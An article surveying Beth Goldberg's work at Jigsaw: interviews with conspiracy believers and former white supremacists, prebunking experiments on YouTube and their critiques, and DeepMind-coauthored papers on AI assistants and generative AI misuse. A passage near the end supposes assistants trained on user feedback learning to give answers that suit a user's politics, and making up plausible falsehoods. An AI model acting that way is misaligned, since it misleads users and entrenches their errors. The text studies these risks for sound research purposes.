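# Beth Goldberg: research on online harms and AI at Google's Jigsaw

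## Education, early career, and posts at Jigsaw and Yale

Beth Goldberg is head of research and design at Jigsaw, a unit within Google that researches and builds technology for social and civic problems, and a lecturer at Yale University's Jackson School of Global Affairs. She studies online harms such as deception, harassment, hate and recruitment to violent extremism. Much of her published work concerns misinformation, which is false information spread with any intent, and disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread to cause harm. She has tested prebunking, which means warning people about manipulation before they encounter it, and has studied the misuse of generative AI with colleagues at Google DeepMind. More recently, she has turned to using AI to improve public conversation.

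Goldberg's work matters partly because she does it at Google, which owns YouTube and the most widely used search engine. Her research on why people believe false claims can reach the staff who decide what billions of users see. Working there also means that she studies problems on her employer's own products, and that much of the testimony about her influence comes from Jigsaw and its contractors.

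### From human rights work to the internet

Goldberg studied international politics and Arabic at Georgetown University, where she earned a BS from the School of Foreign Service, and then earned an MA in Global Affairs and an MBA at Yale, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's 2025 speaker biography, *Beth Goldberg*. A National Academies committee biography, *Evolving Technological, Legal and Social Solutions to Counter Disinformation in Social Media*, lists the Georgetown degree as "International Political Science". The Budapest Forum's *Beth Goldberg* adds security studies and African studies at Georgetown and internet governance at Yale. These additional subjects look like areas of concentration within the same degrees.

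The fullest account of Goldberg's early career comes from Humanity in Action, which runs fellowships on human rights and democracy, but it gives no dates for the main steps. After four years studying conflicts in Africa and the Middle East, she joined the organisation's fellowship in Berlin, which examined how Germany built a pluralistic democracy after the Second World War and why the far right had nonetheless revived there. Two senior fellows then introduced her to Namati, a legal aid organisation, where she took her first full-time job. As a research associate, she supported local advocates in nine emerging democracies, including farmers defending land rights in Sierra Leone and Indian fishermen with environmental claims.

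That job made her question whether international development work strengthened democracy at all, and after the Arab uprisings she also wondered what the internet could contribute. She went to Liberia to look for answers, and worked with USAID, then the US government's development agency, and the non-profit Accountability Lab to widen civic participation and internet access. The same questions led her to graduate school at Yale, where she became a fellow of the Information Society Project, a centre at the law school, and studied how technology companies had come to "govern" speech. Her National Academies biography describes this as ethnographic research on the beginnings of content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform removes or restricts. This is her earliest known use of ethnography, the method she later used at Jigsaw.

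Before joining Google, Goldberg was also a crisis prevention and response researcher at Amnesty International and a consultant at Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression. The Budapest Forum lists both posts but doesn't say where they fall in the sequence of her jobs. She also worked at Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, where she managed programmes for the US State Department on digital security, investigative journalism and access to information in authoritarian countries. Where that work involved the internet, it was mainly about helping activists and reporters use it safely, while much of her later work at Jigsaw concerned people who used it to do harm.

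### Jigsaw

Jigsaw began with a security remit. The Budapest Forum describes its work as countering online censorship, digital attacks, violent extremism, hate and harassment. Its best-known early programme against extremism was the Redirect Method, which used advertising to confront online radicalisation. Yasmin Green, now Jigsaw's chief executive, launched it and started an online network of former violent extremists and survivors of terrorism, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Yasmin Green*. By 2025 the emphasis had moved, and Goldberg's team was applying AI to democratic discourse with partners in the United States and Europe, according to her Copenhagen Democracy Summit biography.

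None of these biographies gives the date Goldberg joined Jigsaw. She was there by November 2019, when she took part in fieldwork for a Jigsaw study in Montana, and in 2020 she was research program manager, responsible for research on violent extremism. The undated Budapest Forum page lists her as head of research. By April 2024 she was head of research and development, and she still held that title in the 2025 Copenhagen biography. SXSW London's *Beth Goldberg* page also uses it. Stanford's *Beth Goldberg* page lists her as "Head of Research & Design", which is probably her latest title.

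Goldberg's job has stayed roughly the same through these changes. She leads a team from several disciplines, which lately includes designers. The team studies how a harm works and then tests ways of reducing it. Outside academics and civil society groups take part in both stages. The results are meant for product teams and policy staff as much as for journals.

### Teaching and committee work

Goldberg is a senior fellow and lecturer at Yale, where she teaches graduate students. Her courses have shifted in subject with her research: "misinformation studies" in the National Academies biography, misinformation and AI in a 2024 Humanity in Action account, AI and information systems in the Copenhagen biography, and "Manipulation & AI" on the Stanford page. She is also a fellow of the Zeit-Stiftung's programme on global governance.

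The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government and public on scientific questions, appointed her to a ten-member committee to plan a workshop on disinformation. Joan Donovan, a scholar of media manipulation, and Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the committee. According to the National Academies, the first planning meeting was on 30 August 2023. Their *Evolving Technological, Legal, and Social Solutions to Counter Online Disinformation* (2024) records that the workshop took place online on 10 and 11 April 2024 and that the organisers chose 14 proposals for discussion from more than 100 submissions.

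Goldberg moderated the technology panel. Its speakers discussed advertising money that reaches disinformation sites, sponsored articles that pass for news, tools that flag false claims, and a standard for attaching verifiable information about origin to images and video. In her own recorded contribution, she drew attention to subtle narratives that build up slowly, which some researchers call "frames". Sponsored content and generative AI can both set such frames, and tools that check one claim at a time are poorly suited to catching them.

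The proceedings also show that the vocabulary is unsettled. They define disinformation by the intent to deceive and the concealment of who is behind it, which is narrower than defining it by intent to harm. They add a third category, malinformation, for factual material taken out of context to mislead or injure, and note that some scholars reject the word "disinformation".

### Interviews with conspiracy theorists

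Goldberg's early research at Jigsaw relied on digital ethnography, which uses interviews and observation to study closely how people think and behave online. The best documented example is a 2019 project with the consultancy ReD Associates. *Fighting Conspiracy Theories Online at Scale* (Park, Zax and Goldberg, 2020) describes the project in detail. Rebekah Park, an anthropologist, and David Zax, a former technology journalist, worked for ReD, while Goldberg represented Jigsaw, the client.

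The team wanted to distinguish dangerous conspiracy theories from harmless ones, so that Google could act against only the dangerous ones. Five researchers interviewed 42 believers in the United States and Britain. They recruited believers in two theories they expected to be harmful: that mass shootings are staged, and that immigration is a plot to eliminate white people. For comparison, they recruited believers in theories they considered harmless, such as that the earth is flat or that aircraft spray the public with chemicals ("chemtrails"). They found participants through Twitter and 4chan, surveys that asked about news sources, and friends of friends. In conversation, they said "alternative narratives" instead of "conspiracy theory". Visits took place in or near participants' homes and lasted several hours, and the researchers recorded only with permission.

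The comparison did not hold for a woman the researchers met in Montana, whom they call Jennifer. She belonged to the supposedly harmless group because she believed the earth was flat. But that belief requires someone to be hiding the truth, and Jennifer had concluded that it was probably a Jewish cabal. She also denied the Holocaust and said that, given the chance, she would attack a member of the cabal in "self-defense". Park, Zax and Goldberg decided that the useful distinction was how much of a believer's life the conspiratorial worldview had taken over. Jennifer's relationship, friendships and weekly meetings all depended on it. They argued that factual rebuttal would fail with her because she dismissed every mainstream source as part of the lie and because the belief helped her make emotional sense of her isolation.

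Lois, a retired marketing professional near San Diego, had believed in chemtrails since her brother pointed some out in 2015, but little else in her life depended on the idea. A researcher asked her to spend a week looking into it again. By then, Google and YouTube had begun to rank authoritative material higher in such searches, and after the week Lois was "80-90%" sure that chemtrails did not exist. The researchers concluded that correction works best early, before a belief is firmly held.

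That conclusion is plausible, and it contributed to Goldberg's later interest in reaching people before they encounter a false claim. But the evidence for it here is thin. Lois was only one person, she knew that a researcher would call at the end of the week, and nobody followed a comparable believer who searched without the improved results. The 42 interviews also cannot establish that flat-earth belief leads to violence as often as belief in a plot against white people does, but they do show that anyone relying on a list of "safe" theories would have overlooked Jennifer.

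The effect on Google is also hard to determine. The researchers write in their abstract that the findings led to changes in the algorithms that determine how easily people find conspiracy content, but they are more cautious in the body of the case study. They presented their results to staff of Jigsaw, Google and YouTube in December 2019, a few months before YouTube removed thousands of videos with false claims about COVID-19, and they acknowledge that they cannot attribute those removals to their research alone. The search results that changed Lois's mind predated the presentation. The clearest effect was that senior policy staff from Google and YouTube joined the follow-up interviews by video call in June and July 2020, when the researchers spoke to about half of the original participants and some new ones.

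Goldberg has since used the research to advise the public. In a 2022 Crooked Media podcast episode, *How to Talk Your Uncle Out of QAnon this Thanksgiving*, she recommended listening with compassion to relatives who believe in a conspiracy theory and sowing doubt about it.

### Former white supremacists

A companion project was about people who had left violent white supremacist movements. Jigsaw's *The Violent White Supremacy Issue* uses their accounts to dispute the image of the "lone wolf" attacker. According to the publication, radicalisation is a social process that happens largely in the open, on mainstream and fringe platforms at once, and the movement keeps backup channels so that a ban from any one platform does little damage. Former members repeatedly told the researchers that they would have left sooner if they had known what a way out looked like or had seen someone who had taken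 it. Jigsaw therefore centred the publication on their stories and named people thinking of leaving as one of its main audiences.

Humanity in Action's *Inside the white supremacist global network* links Goldberg to this study and says that her work involved "infiltrating" the networks. Jigsaw's own introduction instead describes learning from former members, which is different and less hazardous, and doesn't give the number of interviews. Former members are also a selected group, and they may remember their reasons differently from people who stayed. Goldberg's biographies also list harassers and Islamists among the people she has studied, but they give no methods or results for that work.

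### How Generation Z judges information

By 2022 Goldberg and her colleagues were applying the same approach to ordinary young users. For *Practicing Information Sensibility* (Hassoun, Beacock et al., 2023), they studied 35 Americans aged 13 to 24, of whom 16 regularly used fringe platforms or held views they described as outside the mainstream. Participants first had a 90-minute interview, usually in pairs who knew each other, and shared their screens while they looked things up. They then kept a diary of what they came across for a week, and finished with an interview alone. Goldberg is the fourth of six authors, but the names after Amelia Hassoun's are in alphabetical order, so her position doesn't indicate her share of the work.

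The researchers had planned to measure information literacy, the skills of checking sources and spotting fallacies, but they soon changed course. "We just threw out the term information literacy," Green told Business Insider, in a passage reproduced in infoDOCKET's *The Secret Digital Behaviors of Gen Z* (2024). The published paper is milder and presents "information sensibility", a socially informed sense of what a piece of information is worth, as a complement to literacy. Participants mostly came across information in their feeds instead of searching for it, and they judged it by asking what people like them thought and how being wrong would hurt them socially.

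Hassoun and colleagues describe four habits that follow from this. Participants adopted the opinions of a trusted go-to person, preferred first-hand experience to expertise, read the comments to see whether a claim was credible, and stopped looking once they had a good enough answer. Most of these habits could lead people either toward or away from false beliefs. One teenager from a religious family that shared false claims about COVID-19 changed her mind because Justin Bieber, whose faith she admired, said the disease was real. Reading the comments was particularly risky because participants noticed whether a commenter had supplied links but seldom asked whether the commenter was genuine. Only stopping early seemed protective, because it let people leave a question open that a conspiracy theory would have answered for them.

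The sample was small and unrepresentative, as the authors acknowledge, and it included nobody older. The study therefore cannot show that these habits are specific to one generation, and the authors present their views on which ones are as hypotheses. Several participants found information literacy videos patronising and thought they suited grandparents or small children. If people are drawn to a false claim because they want company, a better lesson in logic may not help. One participant ignored everyone who argued with them, but left a neo-Nazi movement because a friend invited them to play Dungeons & Dragons.

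A follow-up applied the idea in a study of 77 people aged 13 to 26 in the United States and India, some of them recovering from disordered eating. In *Beyond Digital Literacy*, Hassoun, Beacock and colleagues (2025), again including Goldberg and Park, argue that young people benefit more from help managing online risks that builds on their existing habits than from having content removed.

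## Prebunking research with Cambridge and Bristol

Goldberg's interviews with conspiracy theorists had suggested that correction works best before a belief takes hold. Prebunking happens even earlier, before people encounter the false claim. It draws on inoculation theory, which the social psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He proposed that exposure to a weakened argument could prepare people to resist the full version, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to prepare the body to fight the real one.

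An inoculation message first warns people that someone may try to mislead them. It then presents a weakened version of the misleading argument and refutes it, so that people have an answer ready when they meet the full version. The warning is meant to make people feel that their views are vulnerable. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, this sense of threat distinguishes inoculation from ordinary literacy training.

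A prebunking message can target a particular claim or a general manipulation technique. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested a message about a claim, one that prepared readers for a petition falsely suggesting that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. A message about a technique might explain that a false dichotomy presents only two options when there are more, so that viewers can spot one in any argument. Prebunking a claim requires knowing in advance that it will spread and establishing that it is false. Prebunking a technique requires neither, but recognizing a technique doesn't show whether a statement is true, since true statements can be emotional or badly argued and false ones can be calm.

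### How the collaboration began

Sander van der Linden, head of the Social Decision-Making Lab at the University of Cambridge, describes the project's origins in his book *Foolproof* (2023). CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has published an excerpt. The Cambridge team travelled to New York to meet Goldberg. With Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, they began regular conversations with Google about inoculating people against extremism on social media.

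According to van der Linden, Goldberg identified the false dichotomy as a common technique in persuasive YouTube videos, including attempts to recruit people into QAnon and ISIS. One ISIS video aimed at Western Muslims was titled "There is no life without Jihad". He also credits her with the idea of placing the inoculation videos in YouTube's advertising slots, which let the Cambridge lab try its existing method on a mass audience, and with persuading YouTube to adapt its "brand lift" survey for a scientific experiment. The survey normally asks viewers whether they recognise a brand. Goldberg is the third of five authors on the resulting paper, after Jon Roozenbeek and van der Linden, both of Cambridge.

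### The 2022 experiments

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five animated videos of about 90 seconds each. Each video covered one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating, or ad hominem attacks, which target a person instead of an argument. The researchers used harmless examples to avoid looking partisan. The false-dichotomy video shows Anakin Skywalker in *Star Wars* telling his mentor, "If you're not with me, then you're my enemy."

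They ran one experiment per video, with about 1,080 Americans in each and 5,416 in all. A random half watched the inoculation video, and the rest watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then read ten invented social media posts, some using the technique and others neutral but on similar subjects. Participants said whether each post used the technique, how confident they were in that answer, whether the post was trustworthy and whether they would share it. For everything except confidence, the main measure was discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The table gives each video's gain in discernment as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

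| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Not statistically significant.

A year later the researchers repeated the emotional-language experiment with 1,068 new participants and varied the order of the questions, in case asking about manipulation first had influenced the answers about sharing. The effects held. They also did not vary consistently with political ideology, education or personality. But for every video the gain was largest in recognising the technique it had just explained, and much smaller in trust and sharing. The sharing results also relied on what people said they would do, minutes after watching.

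The YouTube experiment was a harder test because people had come to watch something else. Over 15 days, the researchers ran the emotional-language and false-dichotomy videos as skippable advertisements for American adults who had recently watched political or news content. The advertisements reached about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. YouTube then showed a random 30% of those viewers one voluntary question within 24 hours, at a median delay of 18.4 hours. Respondents chose from four possible answers to identify the technique used in a sentence, such as one implying that a country must choose between better schools and less street crime. The researchers compared 11,432 responses from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen either video.

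Viewers chose the right answer about 5% more often. The effect size (Cohen's *h*) was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The 5% is best read as percentage points, because an *h* of 0.09 is about 4.5 percentage points if roughly half of people answer correctly. The effect was larger for the false-dichotomy video (0.13) than for the emotional-language one (0.05).

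Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people would have answered correctly without the advertisement. With it, about 550 would, so the advertisement changes about 50 people's answers. A view cost about $0.05, so reaching all 1,000 costs $50, or about a dollar for each additional correct answer. At the same rate, it would add roughly 48,000 correct answers among everyone who watched for 30 seconds. That is cheap, but each is a correct answer to only one question within a day.

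The comparison also has two weaknesses. People in the treatment group had chosen to keep watching an advertisement about manipulation, while the control group included people who would have skipped it, so some of the difference may come from who watched. The test also used only manipulative sentences, so someone who had just become more inclined to see emotional language everywhere would have scored better too.

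### Goldberg's case and the campaigns

Goldberg argues for prebunking on the grounds that false claims keep changing, but "the manipulative tactics and narratives are often repeated and can therefore be predicted", as she said in the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*. Video advertising could then reach millions of people before a harmful narrative spread. Teaching people about techniques also doesn't require anyone to rule on disputed facts, which is especially hard in politics, according to the paper she co-wrote.

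In Tubefilter's *Misinformation is a huge problem on YouTube. Is "prebunking" the solution?* (2022), Goldberg also said that presenting prebunking as self-defence against manipulators "really resonates on both sides of the political aisle". The experiments partly support her, since the videos worked about equally well for people on the left and right. But she linked the appeal to American individualism, so it was unclear how well the message would appeal in other countries.

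Jigsaw tried prebunking abroad within days of the paper's publication. DW's *Google to combat misinfo on Ukrainian refugees* (2022) reported on its autumn 2022 campaign on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which had taken in large numbers of Ukrainian refugees. After consulting more than a dozen local and international organisations, Jigsaw made six videos to counter the narratives that refugees were violent and that they were to blame for the rising cost of living. The videos partly returned to prebunking particular claims, but they also dealt with scapegoating and fearmongering as techniques. Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* reports that the campaign reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in its first two weeks. It also reports that a survey found viewers were better at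 recognising disinformation tactics, but doesn't give the size of the improvement. Van der Linden reports that the effect varied considerably between cultures.

Figures for the later campaigns come from Moonshot, a company that ran them with Google and Jigsaw. Its *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* gives average gains in recognising techniques of 5.4% in Germany and 1.8% in Indonesia in 2023, and 1.5% across Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and Poland in 2024, the year of the European Parliament elections. In Ukraine, where a campaign began in July 2024, the average gain was 8.7%. If these are percentage points, the videos produced about 15 more correct answers per 1,000 viewers in the five-country campaign and 87 more in Ukraine.

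Moonshot measured the Ukrainian results with randomised surveys on YouTube and Meta's platforms that asked viewers to recall a technique and apply it to a headline. It attributes the large gain to local influencers, humour and an appeal to national solidarity. No experiment separated the effects of these factors, and the techniques and audiences differed between campaigns. The best Ukrainian result, 17.8%, was for a video on astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Moonshot suggests that the video gave people a useful name for something they already knew, in which case some of the gain may come from learning the term.

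### Recognising, believing and sharing

Being able to name a manipulation technique is useful only if it changes what people believe or do, and Goldberg helped test whether it changes what they believe. She and Lewandowsky co-authored *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024), which reports five studies with 7,286 participants. Earlier tests had mostly used invented posts that made no true or false claims. These studies used headlines from real stories, some true and some false, and the researchers varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative.

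The emotional-language video again helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. When the researchers combined it with a prompt to think about accuracy, discernment improved because people believed more of the true headlines. The prompt alone did not improve discernment either. The combination is a possible remedy, but the result counts against using the video alone to protect people from false beliefs. The video teaches people to look for manipulative wording, and in these studies, whether a headline used such wording was unrelated to whether it was true.

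In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed participants the same video partway through a simulated feed, without asking them to look for manipulation. They measured how long participants looked at posts and which ones they liked or shared. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed contained no other kind of manipulation. The effect disappeared when the researchers mixed in posts that used the other four techniques, and they found no reliable effect with real tweets. The mixed feed is stronger evidence against the video than the tweets are, because it used posts from the 2022 experiments. The tweets' language was emotional but not necessarily manipulative, and people may have had good reason to share them.

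In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, however, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain on a simulated platform. They found that inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than labelling them as false did. Wang and colleagues object in general to simulations that show one post at a time, because participants can easily tell where to apply what they have learned. On a real feed, people have to remember the lesson unprompted, among many unrelated posts.

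Goldberg and her Cambridge and Bristol collaborators tested the emotional-language video on Twitter, now X, with advertisements they bought in 2021 and 2022. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the two studies. The researchers listed 967,640 users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation, and assigned them to a 30-second version of the video or to a control video. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first study, about 0.47% of the tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites in both groups.

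This doesn't show that the video failed, because few people on the lists saw it. To protect privacy, Twitter directed the advertisements at only about 30% of the listed users, and about a quarter of those watched. At most 7.5% of the sample saw the video, and the researchers could not tell which users had seen it. When they compared different periods before and after the campaign, some comparisons gave statistically significant results in opposite directions.

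Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a short video could change sharing on a large scale. Few users share misinformation, and many of them do so out of partisanship or habit rather than by mistake. A video can only change the behaviour of people who share by mistake, and only if they watch it, remember it and then see something they would otherwise have shared. The researchers suggest that the benefit may be in what people believe or choose to ignore. That is reasonable, but it makes the failure to improve truth discernment in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments more important.

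### How long the effect lasts

The YouTube experiment followed viewers for no more than a day. Maertens, Goldberg and colleagues tested inoculation by text, game and video over about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. In the largest video experiment, the emotional-language video improved discernment by 0.30 standard deviations at first and by 0.23 after 29 days. A second viewing after nine days made little difference (0.25), and neither did a reminder of the threat from misinformation (0.26). A booster video that repeated how to spot manipulative language had a much larger effect (0.44).

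The researchers conclude that inoculation lasts as long as people remember its content. This goes against the traditional emphasis on threat and suggests that a campaign should spend its money on repeating the lesson instead of the warning. The research is less clear about how soon people need a booster. Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that video inoculation can work for a month, but in their discussion they say that its effects lost significance within two weeks without a booster. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of this video decayed within 48 hours. The people in these experiments had also agreed to take part and to return for more questions, and a YouTube user who half-watches an advertisement will probably remember less. Maertens and colleagues warn against taking the comparison with vaccines too far.

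### Discernment or distrust

People can catch more false stories by getting better at telling them apart from true ones, or by becoming more suspicious of all stories. Signal detection theory separates the first ability, called discrimination, from the second tendency, called bias. Suppose someone rejects 60% of false stories and 20% of true ones before training, and 80% of false stories and 40% of true ones afterwards. The standard measure of discrimination, *d′*, converts each rate to a position on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. It is about 1.1 both times, so the person's bias has shifted toward rejecting stories, but their discrimination hasn't improved.

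In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used this approach to re-analyse experiments with inoculation games, mainly *Bad News*, in which players learn manipulation techniques by using them. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, they found that in all but two cases the game made players more suspicious without improving their ability to tell true news from fake. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested the game with true and fake Indian news headlines and also found no evidence that it improved this ability.

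*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The study surveyed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these interventions lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones, although the effects in the United States had disappeared a week later. None of the interventions was a prebunking video, so the study does not show that Goldberg's videos carry the same risk.

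Supporters of inoculation, including van der Linden and Lewandowsky, replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the analysis but points out that all the data came from the group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false stories that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't correct it.

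The criticism that prebunking causes general distrust is fairly weak for Goldberg's videos, because the 2022 laboratory experiments included neutral posts and viewers still got better at telling them from manipulative ones. Stafford's worry about materials applies more directly. The researchers wrote the posts to be clearly manipulative or clearly neutral, and the benefit did not extend to judgements of truth when Pennycook and colleagues used headlines based on real news.

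### The part left to the platform

Prebunking relies on users to protect themselves while the platform goes on recommending the same videos. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues chose YouTube partly because earlier research had found that its recommendation system tended to promote extremist "gurus" who use these techniques. That is a good reason to test prebunking videos there, but also a reason to change the recommendations. In Goldberg's fieldwork, Lois had come to doubt chemtrails after seeing re-ranked search results, without any training in recognizing manipulation.

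Her collaborators accept much of this. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues write that changes to recommendation algorithms must also be considered, though they warn that such changes could restrict free expression, a risk that teaching people about techniques largely avoids. Jigsaw likewise presents prebunking as one approach among several. Advertisements also depend on people watching them, and in the YouTube experiment fewer than one in five people shown a video watched 30 seconds of it.

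Although one of the 2022 researchers worked for Google, which owns YouTube, the team could not check whether people who had seen the videos later watched fewer misleading videos, because YouTube does not publish data on what individual users watch. Google could use that data to answer some of the remaining questions itself.

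## Research with Google DeepMind on AI assistants and AI misuse

In 2024 Goldberg co-wrote two papers with researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discusses problems that this new kind of software might cause. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) documents how people had already misused generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video). The papers extended her earlier work on online manipulation to software that could write a misleading post, invent the person posting it and answer the replies.

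It is hard to tell what Goldberg herself contributed to either paper. The assistants paper has 57 authors, and she is the only one from Jigsaw. Iason Gabriel and Arianna Manzini of DeepMind and Geoff Keeling of Google Research share first authorship. The chapters have separate bylines, and Goldberg is fifth of six authors on the misinformation chapter. Nahema Marchal of DeepMind is first and Josh Goldstein, an outside researcher on influence operations, is last. Goldberg is also fifth of six on the misuse paper, which Marchal led jointly with Rachel Xu of Jigsaw. William Isaac of DeepMind is the last author. Xu's role suggests that a good part of the work was done at Jigsaw, where Goldberg led research.

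### Four risks from AI assistants

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an AI agent that plans and carries out actions for a user, following instructions in ordinary language. Few products could do much of this in early 2024, so the misinformation chapter is mostly a forecast based on evidence about older technology, such as social media and deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, images or audio).

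The forecast starts with users' trust in assistants. People more readily believe friends and family, and users may come to trust an assistant in the same way because it seems competent, knows a lot about them and may even act as a companion. They may then believe it even when it is wrong. The language models behind assistants sometimes make up plausible falsehoods, and a user who doesn't know how an assistant summarises information is less able to notice them.

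Personalisation could make the problem worse. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of the assistants' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An assistant that also had access to a user's past behaviour could learn to give answers that suit the user's politics. The user's views would become harder to correct, and people with different assistants might no longer share enough facts to have a useful argument. In the most extreme scenario in the paper, people let an assistant vote for them.

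Large amounts of cheap synthetic content would harm even people who never used an assistant. Reliable information would become harder to find and verify, and people might begin to doubt everything they read, including sound journalism and scientific consensus. They might also turn to assistants to sort through it all, which would narrow the range of ideas they encountered.

Finally, propagandists could use assistants to spread their messages. Repetition makes a false claim more believable, and an assistant that talks to someone every day has many chances to repeat one. It could also adjust the message to that person's fears. Investigators can often spot a conventional campaign because many accounts post similar material in public, but an assistant talks to each user privately and writes something new every time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got language models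 to write persuasive misinformation in 78 of 100 attempts, though this does not show that anyone would have believed it.

The fear about trust is that people will believe too readily, while the fear about synthetic content is that they will stop believing anything. Both could happen at once, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Repeated warnings that AI makes things up, for example, might reduce misplaced trust but also make people doubt accurate answers. Critics had raised the same problem about prebunking. Goldberg and her co-authors partly anticipate it, since they recommend teaching critical thinking over simply telling the public that AI can spread disinformation.

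The paper is still used as a catalogue of risks. A 2026 summary by the MIT AI Risk Repository, also titled *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, presents the paper as the 24th framework in the repository's collection. The summary covers personalised misinformation and new kinds of disinformation campaign.

### Remedies, and doubts about the harm

The chapter lists many remedies, along with weaknesses in most of them. Developers could stop assistants from expressing political opinions or filter their inputs and outputs, but a model may develop unplanned abilities, so developers would have to keep monitoring it. Assistants could cite their sources, but an advanced model might choose the sources people find persuasive instead of the soundest ones, and some subjects have little reliable material to cite.

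Tools for detecting synthetic content were weak at the time. In a test on English text, OpenAI's detector caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 articles were AI-written, the detector would flag 26 of them along with 81 written by people. Developers can build watermarks into their models' output, but they have little control over what people do with open-source models.

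Gabriel and colleagues also consider rules against using assistants for campaigning or lobbying. When social media companies banned political advertising, critics objected that the bans favoured incumbents, who were already well known and well funded, over newcomers and civil society groups. Labels on AI-generated content are less restrictive but need enforcement. Critics of a 2019 California law requiring bots to identify themselves said it lacked an enforcement mechanism.

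Education is the remedy closest to Goldberg's earlier work. The chapter cites the 2022 inoculation paper, among other research, for the claim that short videos and similar prompts improve what people share. This overstates the 2022 findings, because those experiments measured only what people said they would share. The chapter is more cautious about assistants, and calls for research into whether prebunking works against misinformation from a personalised source.

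How much this matters depends on how far misinformation changes beliefs, and the chapter is uneven on that question. It says there is "compelling evidence" that misinformation fuelled violence in India and racial hatred in Myanmar, and that it led to millions of preventable deaths by discrediting public health sources during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the chapter also reports that some scholars think the prevalence of misinformation on social media has been exaggerated, and that research has not settled whether or how misinformation shapes political beliefs. It cites studies in which recommendation algorithms changed what people saw without measurably changing their political views.

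These positions are compatible, because a rumour can contribute to a killing in one town even if the average false post changes almost nobody's mind. But if political messages mostly fail to persuade, propagandists who use AI assistants to produce more of them would do limited damage, unless a conversation with an AI model persuades people better than a post or an advertisement does. In 2024 the authors could cite only early evidence that AI-written arguments were about as persuasive as human ones.

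### Counting cases of misuse

*Generative AI Misuse* draws on media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. The researchers collected them with a commercial-style "social listening" tool, which gathers material from news sites, blogs and platforms such as X and Reddit, and with a manual search for terms such as "deepfake", "harass" and model names like "ChatGPT". Removing duplicates and irrelevant reports left 191 cases. Two authors independently identified the tactics in each case, discussed disagreements until they agreed, and revised the categories as new patterns appeared. Where a report gave enough detail, they also inferred who was responsible and why, which they describe as an educated guess.

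Marchal and colleagues separate tactics that exploit what a model can do from attacks on the models themselves. They list ten tactics of exploitation, and four of these account for much of the data:

- *Impersonation* means taking on a real person's identity and acting in their name. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, apparently meant to discourage them from voting.
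- *Sockpuppeting* means creating people who don't exist. An army of fake accounts defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit.
- *Falsification* means fabricating evidence, such as documents or pictures of events. A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled the stock market.
- *Scaling and amplification* means using AI to automate work or spread content in bulk. Researchers showed how this could work by using GPT-3, an early language model, to send mass emails to state legislators.

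Nearly nine in ten cases involved ordinary capabilities that took little technical skill to use. The rest were attacks on the models themselves, almost all by researchers looking for weaknesses.

| Goal | Share | Most common tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 27% | Impersonation | A fake Vladimir Putin declaring martial law |
| Profit | 21% | Scaling and amplification | Low-quality AI-written books sold on Amazon |
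| Fraud | 18% | Impersonation | An employee who paid scammers about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues |
| Harassment | 6% | Sexual images made without consent | Fake nude images of high school students |

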